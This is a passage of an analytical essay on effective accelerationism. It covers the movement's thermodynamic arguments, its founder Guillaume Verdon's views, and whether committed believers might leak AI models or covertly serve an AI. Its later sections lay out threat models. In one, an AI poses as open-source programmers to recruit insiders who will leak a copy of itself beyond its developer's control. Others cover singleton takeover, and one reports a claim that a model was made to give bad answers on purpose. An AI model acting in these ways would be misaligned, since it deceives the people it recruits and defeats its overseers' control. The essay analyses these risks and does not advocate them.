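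The theory also applies only to systems that something outside keeps driving. The Sun drives processes on Earth, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe drives it as a whole, so England's equation doesn't support a claim about what the universe favours. Even if the aim were to increase entropy, intelligence would be a poor way to do it. Black holes hold vastly more entropy than all the stars, and throwing matter into one produces far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria, however long they multiply.

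A defender of the notes could answer that a tendency needs time. People have already split uranium that would otherwise have decayed slowly, and a civilisation spread across many stars might release energy that dead matter never would. But people first split uranium deliberately in the 1930s, so this cannot explain why intelligence appeared, and the larger release, even if possible, might not happen before the free energy runs out.

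I think the decisive problem is a change of wording inside the notes.

 

Near the beginning of "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", the favoured futures are those in which matter turns free energy into entropy. By the end, they are those in which civilisations turn it into "utility". England's equations include entropy but not utility. Black holes would serve the goal of entropy better than people do, and the goal of utility doesn't follow from the physics, so Jezos needs some other argument for it.

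More dissipation does not reliably make living things work better. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells. As they gave it more fuel, its efficiency rose, peaked in the middle of the normal range, and then fell while its dissipation kept rising. A model of the chemical clocks that keep daily rhythms also kept time most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

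### Speed

The word "accelerationism" refers to speed, but thermodynamics has little to do with speed. Thermodynamics describes which way a change can go and the minimum energy it requires. Kinetics describes how fast the change happens, which depends on barriers and on whatever helps overcome them. At room temperature and pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, but the barrier between them is high enough that diamonds last for generations.

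England's result illustrates this. It limits only the ratio of the growth rate *g* to the decay rate δ, so a replicator with rates of 2 and 1 has the same minimum dissipation per copy as one with rates of 200 and 100, although the second multiplies a hundred times as fast. England thought *E. coli* might grow dramatically faster without giving off any more heat if its slowest chemical reactions did not limit it. Kinetics can even determine which state a driven system occupies more. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) describes a case in which nobody can tell which of two states will be more occupied without knowing the detailed kinetics, and a designer could make it either one.

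An accelerationist can accept all this and reply that people are the catalyst, so engineers and investors must set the pace if physics doesn't. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that the laws of nature justify the pace. Chemists speed up some reactions and slow down others, because a reaction that releases energy too quickly may destroy the laboratory. Accelerationists and their opponents disagree about whether developing AI quickly carries a similar danger, and thermodynamics cannot settle the question.

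### A tendency is not a duty

Even if the physics were right and the universe did tend towards greater intelligence, it would not follow that anyone ought to help. David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. For most of history a large share of children died of natural causes before they grew up, and hardly anyone thinks this makes vaccination wrong. A reader who commented beneath the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is to recycle her nutrients.

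People have also drawn quite different duties from the same science. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites the "thermodynamic imperative" of Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." Ostwald's rule is at least as good a reason to insulate homes as to build data centres.

Accelerationists have two replies. One is that resistance is futile, so we may as well join in. But if resistance were futile, there would be no need to tell anyone to stop resisting. The better reply is Jezos's argument that a society which adapts will eventually outperform one that stands still, so anyone who wants civilisation to last should want it to adapt. This commits no fallacy, because it appeals to a goal most people share rather than to a cosmic duty. But it leaves open whether a particular technology is more likely to preserve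 civilisation or to end it.

These objections would probably not shake many believers, because some believers do not rely on the physics. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) quotes the notes with approval and agrees that we should align ourselves with the will of the universe, but suggests that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. Someone who accepts the conclusion while doubting the premise was attracted by something else, in this case the doctrine's likeness to the optimistic futurism of the 1990s. The doctrine's conclusion is therefore a better guide to what believers might do than the quality of its proof.

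### What a believer has to do

The doctrine requires very little of any individual believer. The closest the notes come to a personal instruction is the remark that working directly on technologies to carry intelligence beyond biology is among the best ways to help. Most of the other recommendations are for societies, which should keep markets free, allow experiments and avoid heavy regulation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper hostile to the movement, lists among the movement's main arguments that everything good comes from growth, that free markets organise a technological society best, that human wants are infinite, and that intelligence and energy use should drive each other upwards without end. A software engineer could live up to all of this by doing an ordinary job.

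The doctrine also imposes nothing like the burdens of a strict church. The Turing Church writer looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none, while admitting to preferring calm contemplation of the future, or "slow/acc".

Calm is a reasonable response to a doctrine of inevitability. An act that would harm the believer is worth considering only if the probability that it makes a difference, multiplied by the value of that difference, is greater than the harm. If physics guarantees the outcome, one person can change only when it happens, and probably not by much, so a believer would have little reason to risk a few years in prison.

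The history of Marxism is a reason not to rely on this argument. Marxists also believed that their victory was inevitable, and many of them still went to prison for the cause. Georgi Plekhanov, one of the founders of Russian Marxism, pointed out in 1898 that belief in fate had often gone with great energy, as it did among the English Puritans. A person who has already decided to act may be encouraged by the belief that the effort cannot be wasted. But Marxists had other reasons to act. They could see the poverty they wanted to end, whereas the main beneficiaries of e/acc's programme do not exist yet. They also had comrades and a party that expected things of them.

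According to Mother Jones, the movement's fans regard faster innovation as both morally good and inevitable, yet its best-known slogan is the more urgent "accelerate or die". Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* criticises the slogan as a false choice. The notes call any attempt to hold civilisation in its present state "a recipe for catastrophic failure". The New Atlantis reports a fear among effective accelerationists that public worry about the industry could "extinguish the light of tech itself". If opponents could do that, the outcome is not inevitable, and *V* becomes enormous. A believer who thinks the whole future of intelligence is at stake might consider even a one-in-a-million chance of saving it worth a prison sentence. The notes contain no such calculation, which is much more typical of effective altruists, whom the movement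 mocks.

The two messages can be reconciled if the general trend is certain but our place in it is not. Evolution continued after the dodo died out, and intelligence might flourish somewhere in the universe even if our civilisation fails. The believer would then be fighting for our place in the trend rather than for the trend itself. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023), Verdon called the thought of alien visitors useful for instilling a sense of urgency, so that people would increase their capabilities and neither an AI nor a foreign intelligence could disrupt them. Someone moved by that urgency wants human beings to be formidable and has no obvious reason to take risks for an AI that might displace them.

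### Three requests to one engineer

An acquaintance from the movement might ask an engineer at an AI company, who has read the notes and believes them, to speak publicly against a bill that would require a government licence to train large models. The texts directly support this request. Jezos argues at length that central control fails, and he contrasts letting a free market find uses for a new technology with "fear-mongering" about it. Speaking up might annoy the engineer's employer or some of her friends, but it is lawful and she can stop whenever she likes.

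The acquaintance then asks her to publish some software that she wrote in her own time and has every right to release. The notes still support this request well, though less directly. They praise experiment and variety, and free software lets more people experiment. But the notes do not mention open publication, and they also praise markets, in which companies make money partly by keeping things to themselves. An equally sincere believer could instead start a company and sell the software.

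Finally, the acquaintance asks her to copy her employer's unreleased model in secret, hand it to a stranger and tell nobody. The notes do not discuss when a believer may break the law, whom she should obey, what she should keep secret or what she should be prepared to suffer. A determined reader could still find some encouragement in them, because they treat regulation as a drag on progress and contain no rule against theft or deceit. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) sums up the movement's aim as accelerating technological civilisation "by any means necessary", which would cover almost anything, but that is a critic's phrase and the notes contain nothing like it.

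Communist doctrine was explicit on these points. In 1920 the Communist International, the Moscow-led association of communist parties, required its members to build an illegal organisation alongside the legal one. A young communist whom the party asked to go underground could find the requirement in its published rules. The engineer would have to work out her duty for herself, and two of Jezos's arguments would count against stealing from her company. If markets are intelligent because they direct resources to useful companies, stealing from a company overrides that allocation. And if nobody can predict the effects of intervening in a complex system, she cannot predict the effects of her theft, particularly as she would be acting alone on very partial information.

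A long secret career would be even harder to justify from these texts. A believer would have to hide her opinions, avoid others in the movement and perhaps pass up the chance to start something of her own. She would be giving up most of what the doctrine praises to do something it never mentions. A single theft would be easier to justify. If a ban were due to take effect the next morning and she believed it would end progress for good, "accelerate or die" might be enough to justify the theft to her.

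## Whom an effective accelerationist would be serving

Kim Philby reported to Soviet officers and Ana Montes to Cuban ones. Effective accelerationists revere technocapital, their name for technology and markets seen as one self-improving process. A process cannot meet an agent, read a stolen document or ask for another. Taken literally, technocapital therefore does not satisfy the second of the five premises, which requires a principal that members could serve.

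Communism had the same difficulty, since nobody could take orders from Marx's laws of history either. But the Soviet Union claimed to be carrying out those laws, and many communists abroad believed it. Something would have to make a similar claim about technocapital. The most likely candidates are an AI system, an AI company, a country and the open-source community (the programmers who publish AI software and models for anyone to use).

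In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers, the movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon, gave the fullest recent evidence of which of these he would accept. The movement has no membership rules, so Verdon cannot bind anyone else in it, but nobody else's views have shaped it as much.

### An AI as heir

The founding texts are unusually favourable to machines. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes parts of the movement, and Beff Jezos in particular, as post-humanist, meaning they think intelligence is worth continuing even if it is no longer biological or human. It argues that humans would never have appeared if every ancestral species had feared its successors. It also dismisses the fear that unconscious machines might replace us, arguing that evolution would favour conscious ones. The notes offer no evidence for this, but a reader who accepts it would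 expect whichever machines prevailed to be conscious, and so would lose a common reason for hesitating to help a machine.

Verdon went further in 2026, telling Hsu that people talk a lot about aligning machines with human wishes, and that he was also interested in aligning human culture with the "persistence of machines". He wanted a morality that did not depend on what a mind is made of, and he expected serious debate about machine consciousness soon.

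Verdon explained this as an attempt to avoid a war between people and AI, though out of context it could pass for a call to serve an AI. He said present systems have little or no interest in preserving themselves, since they start up, work from some notes and shut down again. If that changed, he said, people who wanted to unplug machines or bomb data centres would give the systems a reason to fight. He said he wanted a symbiosis in which neither side was a parasite on the other, modelled on trade, which already gets selfish people and companies to cooperate.

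Post-humanism also removes an objection to serving an AI without supplying a reason to do it. Someone can believe that foreigners matter as much as compatriots without becoming a foreign agent. An accelerationist would have to decide, as Montes did about Cuba, that a particular AI was in the right and needed help. That would be difficult for someone who expects competition to sort good designs from bad ones. On that view, a model retired because customers no longer want it has lost the competition, and rescuing it would be like secretly propping up a bankrupt firm.

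A government order to destroy a model would be different, because a believer could see it as interference with the competition and might think the model deserved protection. But little in Verdon's own view of the future would encourage a rescuer. He expects some people to stay biological, others to merge with machines, and some machines to go their own way, and he said he was "at peace with all these paths happening". He would upload his own mind if he could, but he does not feel he needs to live forever.

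### One AI or many

The same interview contains a much more passionate strand of the doctrine, one opposed to any AI that tried to rule. Verdon's great fear is what he calls a singleton, an AI with no rival able to check it. When Hsu asked what nightmare would follow if people who fear AI got their way, Verdon described a world government that took over the best laboratories, persuaded the public that AI was too dangerous for ordinary people to have, and then used its one AI to "engineer consent for anything". Elections would continue but mean nothing. He said he "would rather die than let that outcome happen", though he then added that he might move to Mars with Elon Musk instead.

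Verdon talks of dying for a cause only once in the interview, and that cause is preventing rule by an AI. He gives Mars as an alternative, which suggests that he had not thought hard about martyrdom. Still, the sentiment follows from his 2022 argument against central control, which he now applies to AI. He argues that if one company, country or machine becomes far more capable than the rest, it can predict what they will do and dominate them. If every country builds its own singleton, he expects wars between them. He would rather have many AIs of similar strength, so that no single capture or failure decides everything.

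Verdon holds both views, so they do not neatly divide the movement into people who would serve an AI and people who would fight one. Together, they mean that machines may inherit the future but no single machine may control it. A consistent follower of Verdon would therefore not help an AI that openly sought sole power, but might help one that wanted only to survive alongside others.

This protection depends on the believer being able to tell the two apart, and an AI's ambitions might not show until it was well ahead. Vitalik Buterin, the defender of d/acc, described the danger in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. He explained that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If they grow faster than exponentially, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead, and in the worst case, whoever makes one sudden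 discovery goes on to make all the others first.

Suppose one AI starts with a capability of 1.1 and its rival with 1. If each grows in proportion to its own size, the leader will always be 10 per cent ahead. Now suppose that each grows in proportion to the square of its size, because a more capable AI is also better at improving itself. An AI that starts at *x*₀ then reaches *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*) at time *t*. When *t* is 0.9, the rival has reached 10 and the leader 110. Nobody knows whether AI will grow like this, and shortages of chips and electricity would slow it down at some point. But if it does, a believer could in good conscience help one modest competitor among many, and that AI could later get so far ahead that no other could compete with it.

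Verdon and Buterin argued about this in person in a debate that a16z crypto released in March 2026. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a second-hand summary from the cryptocurrency press, Verdon held that broad competition spreads power faster than regulation or any technical safeguard can concentrate it. The news site Coinlive, also reporting at second hand, says the risk that keeps Buterin awake is permanent authoritarian control, with surveillance so complete that dissent never starts. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile to reduce such risks. Both men, then, regard control by a single party as a disaster but disagree about how to prevent it. Verdon's answer is more useful to an ambitious AI, because someone who trusts competition to keep every AI in check has less reason to examine a particular AI's goals.

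### Companies and countries

An AI company can at least employ people and tell them what to do. Effective accelerationism also favors companies. Verdon told Hsu that they adapt quickly because badly run ones fail, and he advised a hypothetical young man with a technical education to consider rocket companies, biotechnology or the less fearful AI laboratories. He was delighted with Musk and called his pitch for SpaceX "straight up e/acc gospel".

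But he added almost immediately that he wanted Musk to have competitors. His loyalty is to competition between companies, which gives someone who shares his views no reason to go to prison for one of them. Most people who steal secrets for a company want money or a better job, so the company hardly needs a philosophy to attract them.

Hostility to a company is a likelier motive. Verdon said in an interview that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was "obsessed with singleton AI" and close to building one. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Trump administration over its Fable and Mythos models, which Verdon took as proof of his argument. He said Anthropic had concentrated so much capability in one place that it lost control of its own model to the government. He also accused it of making Fable quietly give bad answers about machine learning. He thought the dispute would never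 have arisen if OpenAI and Musk's xAI had models as strong as Mythos.

An employee who believed all this might conclude that passing Anthropic's secrets to a rival would make the world safer. Some physicists who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union reasoned similarly about an American monopoly on the bomb. Theodore Hall, who worked at Los Alamos as a teenager, later said such a monopoly had seemed dangerous to him. Verdon did not recommend passing on secrets. He thinks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a good person who underestimates how dishonest other people can be, and his remedy is to work for somebody else.

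The atomic spies also had a country to give their secrets to. Most ideological spies have served states, which have trained officers, money and somewhere to flee to. But Verdon called governments "the last people I want in charge of AI", because bad ones don't go bankrupt. He supports the current American administration's AI policy. He left Canada because he thought it was going in the wrong direction, and he is now working towards American citizenship. His preference for one country over another resembles a customer's preference for a better shop. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* recommends this attitude in a footnote about "network states", the investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea of new, partly online countries that people would choose to join. The footnote describes an archipelago of them competing for members and capital.

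China would be the obvious foreign principal because it is the main rival of the United States in AI. One of the film-makers asked Verdon whether he would want China to continue developing AI if America paused. Someone loyal only to the progress of intelligence ought to say yes. Verdon avoided the choice by saying that both countries would secretly cheat. An accelerationist might still help China if America banned advanced AI and China did not, but nothing Verdon said supports doing so, and he would presumably object to a Chinese singleton as much as to any other.

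### Open source

Of the four candidates, the open-source community has the clearest support. Verdon advised people who want a good future to "contribute to open source, join the alternative labs, try to equilibrate power". He wants everyone to own a personal AI that learns from them and that they control. He also wants a right to own the computers that run AI, equivalent to the American Second Amendment right to bear arms, so that no government can keep them for itself. Open source is also common ground with his opponents, since a16z crypto lists the importance of open source and decentralisation among the subjects of his debate with Buterin.

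But this community has no headquarters or officers, and its members work by publishing, so it could not direct a secret agent for ten years and would have little use for one. It can still benefit from a single act, such as the leak of a model, because the leaker needs no instructions, only a place to put the files. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers, an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and thousands of people were soon running the model on their own machines. Nobody has publicly established who did it or why, and there is no evidence that effective accelerationism was involved. Yet the result was close to what Verdon recommends, and it did not require a network of agents.

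A leak of a frontier model today would spread power less evenly. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* points out that a handful of companies make the necessary chips and a few others own the largest clusters of them. Verdon guessed that running Mythos might take a cluster drawing about a megawatt. Such a leak might therefore mainly benefit rival companies and governments, which an accelerationist would be less drawn to helping than the public.

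### Serving without knowing it

Many agents have not known whom they were serving. Intelligence officers call it false-flag recruitment when a recruiter pretends to work for someone else. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, described an example in his memoirs. In the 1960s, a devout Catholic who worked as an interpreter at a NATO headquarters in France fell in love with an East German agent who said he was a Danish officer. She agreed to pass him documents, believing that Denmark, as a small ally, wanted to know more of what NATO was planning. The documents went to East Berlin. When her conscience troubled her, Wolf's service supplied a false priest to hear her confession.

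The interpreter would probably have refused to help East Germany, but her loyalty only had to fit the cause she thought she was serving. The second premise therefore requires both a real principal that can use what the agent provides and an agent who believes in some principal or cause worth the risk, which need not be the real principal.

This considerably weakens the decentralist objection. Verdon's hatred of singletons would stop his followers from knowingly helping an AI seize sole power, but it might make them keener to help one that posed as a group of programmers trying to break a monopoly. An AI that wanted a copy of itself outside its developer's control would benefit from a leak as much as the open-source community would. For this purpose, a believer who distrusts every central power could be more useful than a post-humanist who would gladly see machines take humanity's place.

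Verdon told Hsu that most people who fear AI mean well but that power-seekers exploit their good intentions, as a parasite exploits the immune system. In his account, the heads of AI laboratories used a "cult" of safety-minded researchers to recruit talented staff, and might push the researchers aside once the work was done. He did not consider that someone could exploit accelerationists in the same way, although an AI that could manipulate a whole population, like the singleton he describes, could presumably manipulate them too.

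Deception is limited because the false cause has to explain the task. Someone who believes in open source might accept a request to publish a model, but would find it odd to be told to hide a copy from everyone or to weaken a company's security year after year. With each further request, the agent is more likely to notice that the story makes no sense, so deception helps more with a single act than with sustained service. A cautious person would also wonder who was really asking. In 2009 Stewart Nozette, an American scientist with access to secret satellite programmes, agreed to sell information to a man he thought was an Israeli intelligence officer. The man worked for the FBI, and Nozette was sentenced to 13 years in prison.

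An AI that hides its identity also doesn't particularly need accelerationists. It could pose as an employer, a journalist or a foreign government and approach people who had never heard of the movement. Post-humanism, the movement's most distinctive contribution, matters only to an AI that admits what it is. To a concealed AI, e/acc offers a group of people who already think that spreading powerful models is right, but that belief is also common among programmers who want nothing to do with the movement.

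## How many members there are and how committed they are

Effective accelerationism has no membership roll or dues, so nobody can say how many members it has. This makes it hard to test the third premise, that some members are both committed and usefully placed. The available figures cover overlapping groups of very different sizes, such as people who follow the movement's main accounts, put "e/acc" in their profiles, or have attended its events or written for it. An agent would most likely come from among the people who have organised their lives around the movement, and nobody has counted them.

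### Four ways of counting

The follower counts with the clearest dates come from December 2023. On 1 December, Emily Baker-White's *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (2023), the *Forbes* article that identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, reported that the Jezos account had 50,000 followers. Soon afterwards, Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* reported 67,100. Much of the increase probably came from people curious about a man in the news. Following an account takes one click, and the total includes reporters, critics and automated accounts. Still, it shows how far the movement's audience had grown. The 2022 posts about e/acc recorded in Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* had collected only about 170 to 200 likes each over six months or more.

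Nobody seems to have published a count of the profiles that carry the label. Baker-White wrote that "several dozen" Silicon Valley luminaries, including some prominent investors, had begun to align themselves with the movement. The New Atlantis also names Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official, and a co-founder each from the software companies Notion and Intercom. But Santiago Cortés found that many more of the profiles belonged to ordinary users who perhaps hoped to associate themselves with such people. The label also had at least seven variants, so anyone counting would have to decide which ones to include.

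The best figure for attendance at events is "hundreds", which the journalist Kevin Roose reported in *The Automation Race* for "Keep AI Open", a party in a three-storey San Francisco nightclub in November 2023. Many of the guests may have had other reasons to be there, since OpenAI had held an event for developers several blocks away that day and the musician Grimes was the DJ. Roose also mentions hackathons but gives no attendance for them. In *What is up with e/acc*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter remembers large meetups in London that no longer take place, although similar, smaller ones continue under other names. The founding newsletter had four writers, and nobody has counted those who came later.

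There is no figure for how many people have organised their lives around the movement, and it would be hard to produce one. An American communist in the 1930s might spend several evenings a week at party meetings and sell the *Daily Worker* on street corners, so the neighbours could see the commitment. An equally devoted effective accelerationist will probably start a company or write software, as many people do who have never heard of e/acc. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly said that, apart from some posting on Twitter, e/accs have nothing to do that other technology enthusiasts don't already do.

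Verdon seems to have intended effective accelerationism to honour people for the jobs they already have. Roose quotes him explaining in 2023 that friends who worked on powerful technologies got depressed because "the whole system" told them they were bad. His answer was to "make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Such an ideology can attract many of them without changing how they live.

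### What the members agree on

The movement's size matters less if its members hold different beliefs. The only data on their politics come from an informal Twitter poll, reported by The New Atlantis, in which effective accelerationists split roughly evenly between left and right. The magazine said the result might be informative because the movement was so close-knit and so much of it was online. But respondents chose whether to take part, and the poll predates the 2024 presidential election, when many technology figures moved closer to Donald Trump.

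The LessWrong commenters of 2026 also disagreed about the movement's politics. One described e/acc as a symptom of right-wing frustration with moralising progressives. Another said most of its supporters were apolitical and simply liked new technology. A third had met radical leftists who wanted AI to advance quickly so that the people now in power would have less chance to use it to entrench themselves.

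One commenter divides effective accelerationists into three groups by doctrine: those who think humans deserve to be replaced, those who follow Jezos in shouting for acceleration at all costs because it makes a better meme, and those who want open-source AI and suspect that regulation is a grab for power. The commenter guesses that the third group is the largest and the first the smallest. Another participant also calls believers in AI as humanity's successor a "relatively small, fairly wacky group". If these impressions are right, the people most likely to sympathise with an openly ambitious AI, those who want AI to replace humanity, are a minority within a movement that is itself small.

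American communists of the 1930s had far more in common than effective accelerationists do. They shared a theory of history and a foreign state to defend, and the party told them what to think about most new events. A broad shared outlook is not essential to commitment, since animal liberation activists have gone to prison while agreeing about much less. But those activists did agree on their cause, whereas effective accelerationists disagree about whether the aim is better medicine, freedom from regulators or a successor to humanity.

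### Whether the movement is dying

The 2026 LessWrong essay that declared e/acc mostly dead contains no counts. It bases its claim on how rarely anyone now mentions the movement on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. The end of the London meetups also suggests decline, as does the opening post of *What is up with e/acc*, whose author could find "very few notable" members. All of this evidence comes from LessWrong, however, where fear of advanced AI is common and few effective accelerationists spend time. One who replied there, an admirer of Jezos, said that the group seems not to exist because it is decentralised and its members do not always use the name.

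Some of the silence may also be due to Twitter's decline. Benjamin Noys, writing in e-flux about accelerationism in general, says that the decay of online platforms has left "a sparser and more vitriolic scene". A movement that formed on one website would look smaller as that website got worse, even if its members' views hadn't changed.

The essay argues that believing in AI no longer set accelerationists apart, just as the skills of early internet hackers stopped making them special once everybody was online. There is good evidence that the belief has become ordinary. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) complains that mainstream debate treats it as settled fact that AI is the most transformative technology of all time and that people can only adapt to it. She also points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors depended heavily on the claim that superhuman AI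 was close.

The essay also describes disappointment. Students who used to rave about each new model now dread looking for work, and founders find that anyone can copy their product. This is a different explanation from no longer feeling special, because some of these people also no longer expect AI to make their lives better.

The reader who replied that e/acc had faded because it won compared it with Dada and Futurism, art movements that were shocking at first and then lost prominence as the art world moved in their direction. But it is disputed whether e/acc's programme has been adopted. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that accelerationists badly damaged their own cause by supporting Trump.

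Verdon's own activity is the best evidence against the claim that the movement has died. He debated Vitalik Buterin and gave a long interview in 2026, and according to the LessWrong post, a recent documentary, *The AI Doc*, gave him perhaps more screen time than any other optimist. But a founder can keep giving interviews long after his followers have left, and film-makers who need an optimist may choose him because they already know of him. The evidence suggests that use of the label has declined, but not by how much. It is weak evidence of how many people want AI developed quickly, and that number may well have grown.

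The reasons people left affect how much their leaving reduces the risk of covert agents. Someone who joined to stand out was never a promising covert agent, since successful covert work goes unnoticed. Someone who left disappointed has lost the conviction that such work would need. But someone who left because the cause was winning may still believe all of it, and might return if a government banned advanced AI.

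### Whether those who remain are more committed

If the least committed members leave first, those who remain will be more committed on average. Suppose that the movement once had 20,000 members, of whom 1,000 were committed, and that a fifth of the committed members and nine-tenths of the others then left. That would leave 2,700 members, 800 of them committed. The committed share would have risen from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent, but the number of committed members would have fallen by 200. Because the number of possible agents depends on the number of committed members, a movement can become less dangerous as it shrinks even if it looks more fanatical.

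The example also assumes that people stay because they are committed. A strict church loses its half-hearted members because membership demands a lot of them, but an effective accelerationist can keep "e/acc" in a profile for years without doing anything else, perhaps because it is good for business or because they have forgotten it is there. Some serious believers have dropped the label. One LessWrong commenter thinks that there are far more believers than people on the forum suppose, and that they just don't talk about it as much as people worried about AI do.

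Decline could make the remaining believers more dangerous if it drew them closer together or persuaded them that they were under attack. Doug McAdam found that ties to other participants matter more than attitudes, which is a reason to watch for closer ties among those who remain. The loss of large meetups is evidence against such closeness, but a few friends in a private chat could be closer than the crowd at a large meetup, and outsiders would not know.

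The American Communist Party shows that a small, devoted membership is not necessarily useful to a principal seeking covert agents. The party fell from about 20,000 members at the start of 1956 to perhaps 3,000 in 1958, after Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin and Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. Those who stayed were remarkably loyal, but the FBI had informants throughout the party, and Soviet intelligence had been wary of using party members since defectors exposed Soviet networks in 1945.

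### An estimate

A rough calculation shows which of these uncertainties matter most. Its inputs are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that 20,000 people identify with e/acc, fewer than a third of the followers Jezos had in December 2023, and that 5 per cent of them, or 1,000, are committed. Suppose also that 5 per cent of those, or 50, have useful access, for example to an unreleased model or a company's security systems. If 1 per cent of those 50 would be willing to act as covert agents, the expected number of willing people is 0.5.

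If the 50 decide independently, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

| Case | Identify with e/acc | Committed | Usefully placed | Willing | Expected people | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20,000 | 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Fewer willing | 20,000 | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |
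| Smaller movement | 2,000 | 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.05 | 5% |
| More committed and better placed | 20,000 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 2 | 87% |
| Less committed, worse placed and fewer willing | 20,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.2% |

Nobody has evidence that would exclude any of these rows, so the calculation cannot serve as a forecast. Its least certain input is willingness, which could easily be a hundred times smaller than 1 per cent. Better counting could narrow the range for the number of people who identify with the movement. The share who are usefully placed is uncertain in both directions. The movement attracts engineers, some of whom must work at AI companies, but one LessWrong commenter knew of no really senior figure at the main laboratories who belonged to it.

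The assumption of independence matters too. Willingness might instead depend on a shared event, such as a ban on advanced AI. If the event has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and would make each of the 50 people 10 per cent likely to be willing, the expected number is still 0.5. But the chance of at least one willing person falls to about 10 per cent, because nobody is willing unless the event happens. If it does happen, the expected number rises to five, so a company that had seen no trouble for years could face several cases in the same month.

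Some willing people would also never find an opportunity or a principal, so the actual number of agents would be lower than the number in the table.

### The communist ratio

The best-documented comparison comes from Venona, an American codebreaking project that began in 1943 and eventually decrypted part of the wartime cable traffic between Moscow and Soviet intelligence officers in the United States. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents in the decrypts who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Codebreakers never matched about half of the cover names to real people. The Communist Party had between 50,000 and 80,000 members in those years, or roughly 140 to 230 for every source.

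At one in 200, a movement of 20,000 would contain 100 agents. The table's starting values give 0.5, 200 times fewer. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of member. Communists paid dues, attended meetings and accepted party discipline, so the fairer comparison is with the 1,000 committed accelerationists. One in 200 of them would be five people, still ten times the estimate.

The ratio is uncertain. The codebreakers read about half of the 1944 messages from the main Soviet intelligence station in New York but less than 2 per cent of those from 1945, so they must have missed some sources. People also joined and left the party constantly, so many more Americans had been members at some point than belonged in any one year. Some people on the list were not party members, and some may not have been spies. The journalist Victor Navasky objected that Haynes and Klehr listed people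 who had knowingly passed secrets alongside others whose names had merely come up in the cables.

Even an exact ratio would be a poor guide to effective accelerationism, because it reflects the combined effect of belief and a recruiting organisation. Soviet officers worked in the United States under diplomatic cover, and the Communist Party's leader, Earl Browder, helped them find suitable people. The party also kept records, so an officer could ask it which members were reliable. The Soviet Union was fighting Germany from 1941 and was an American ally by the end of that year, so a communist in a government office could think of passing on documents as helping an ally. The New Deal and then the war had brought thousands of young radicals into government before officials began to check their loyalties carefully. Effective accelerationists have no ally like the Soviet Union and no one like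 Browder to vouch for them.

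## Whether joking and sincere commitment can go together

Effective accelerationism is seldom serious in tone. The fourth premise is that this joking style does not prevent serious commitment. It could be false, because people who spend years turning their beliefs into jokes may become unable to hold any belief firmly enough to suffer for it.

The movement has included jokes from the start. The name Beff Jezos is a parody, and the launch post was partly a "shitpost". On Twitter, Jezos has described e/acc as "a memetic optimism virus", "a meta-religion" and "not a cult". According to 404 Media, Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto named the parody account a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, alongside Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith.

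The insults are jokes too. Besides "decel" there is "safetycel", for someone who wants safety to come first. Its ending comes from "incel", the name for men in misogynistic online communities who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The spin-off labels, or "forks" (a programmers' word for separate versions of a project), multiplied until people mocked them too. Santiago Cortés quotes a post from 7 September 2023 with a mock entrance test, "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks", and another that called such labels "pronouns for tech people".

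Some of this was marketing. Guillaume Verdon told Baker-White that anyone who wants to create an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. He also called himself "just a gentle Canadian" and blamed algorithms for amplifying his persona's intensity. But in March 2023 the musician Grimes, a sympathiser, warned the founders that they were "freaking people out" and driving non-profits to press for regulation, according to The New Atlantis.

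### What the jokes do

Stating a belief as a joke gives the speaker ironic distance, which is the ability to say later that it was only a joke. Most research on this concerns neo-Nazis, white nationalists and incels. Effective accelerationism has different aims, but it developed in the same internet culture and uses similar humour.

The most obvious use of irony is denial, and GNET describes how far-right speakers have used it to disclaim any real commitment to ideas they keep spreading. After *Forbes* identified Verdon in December 2023, the technology commentator Mike Solana similarly objected that e/acc was neither a cult nor even a movement, only a funny meme in favour of technology. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, answered that memes do not write several manifestos or "put badges of loyalty into their bios". A reader replied that an idea could turn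 its adopters into fanatics before it had produced a movement.

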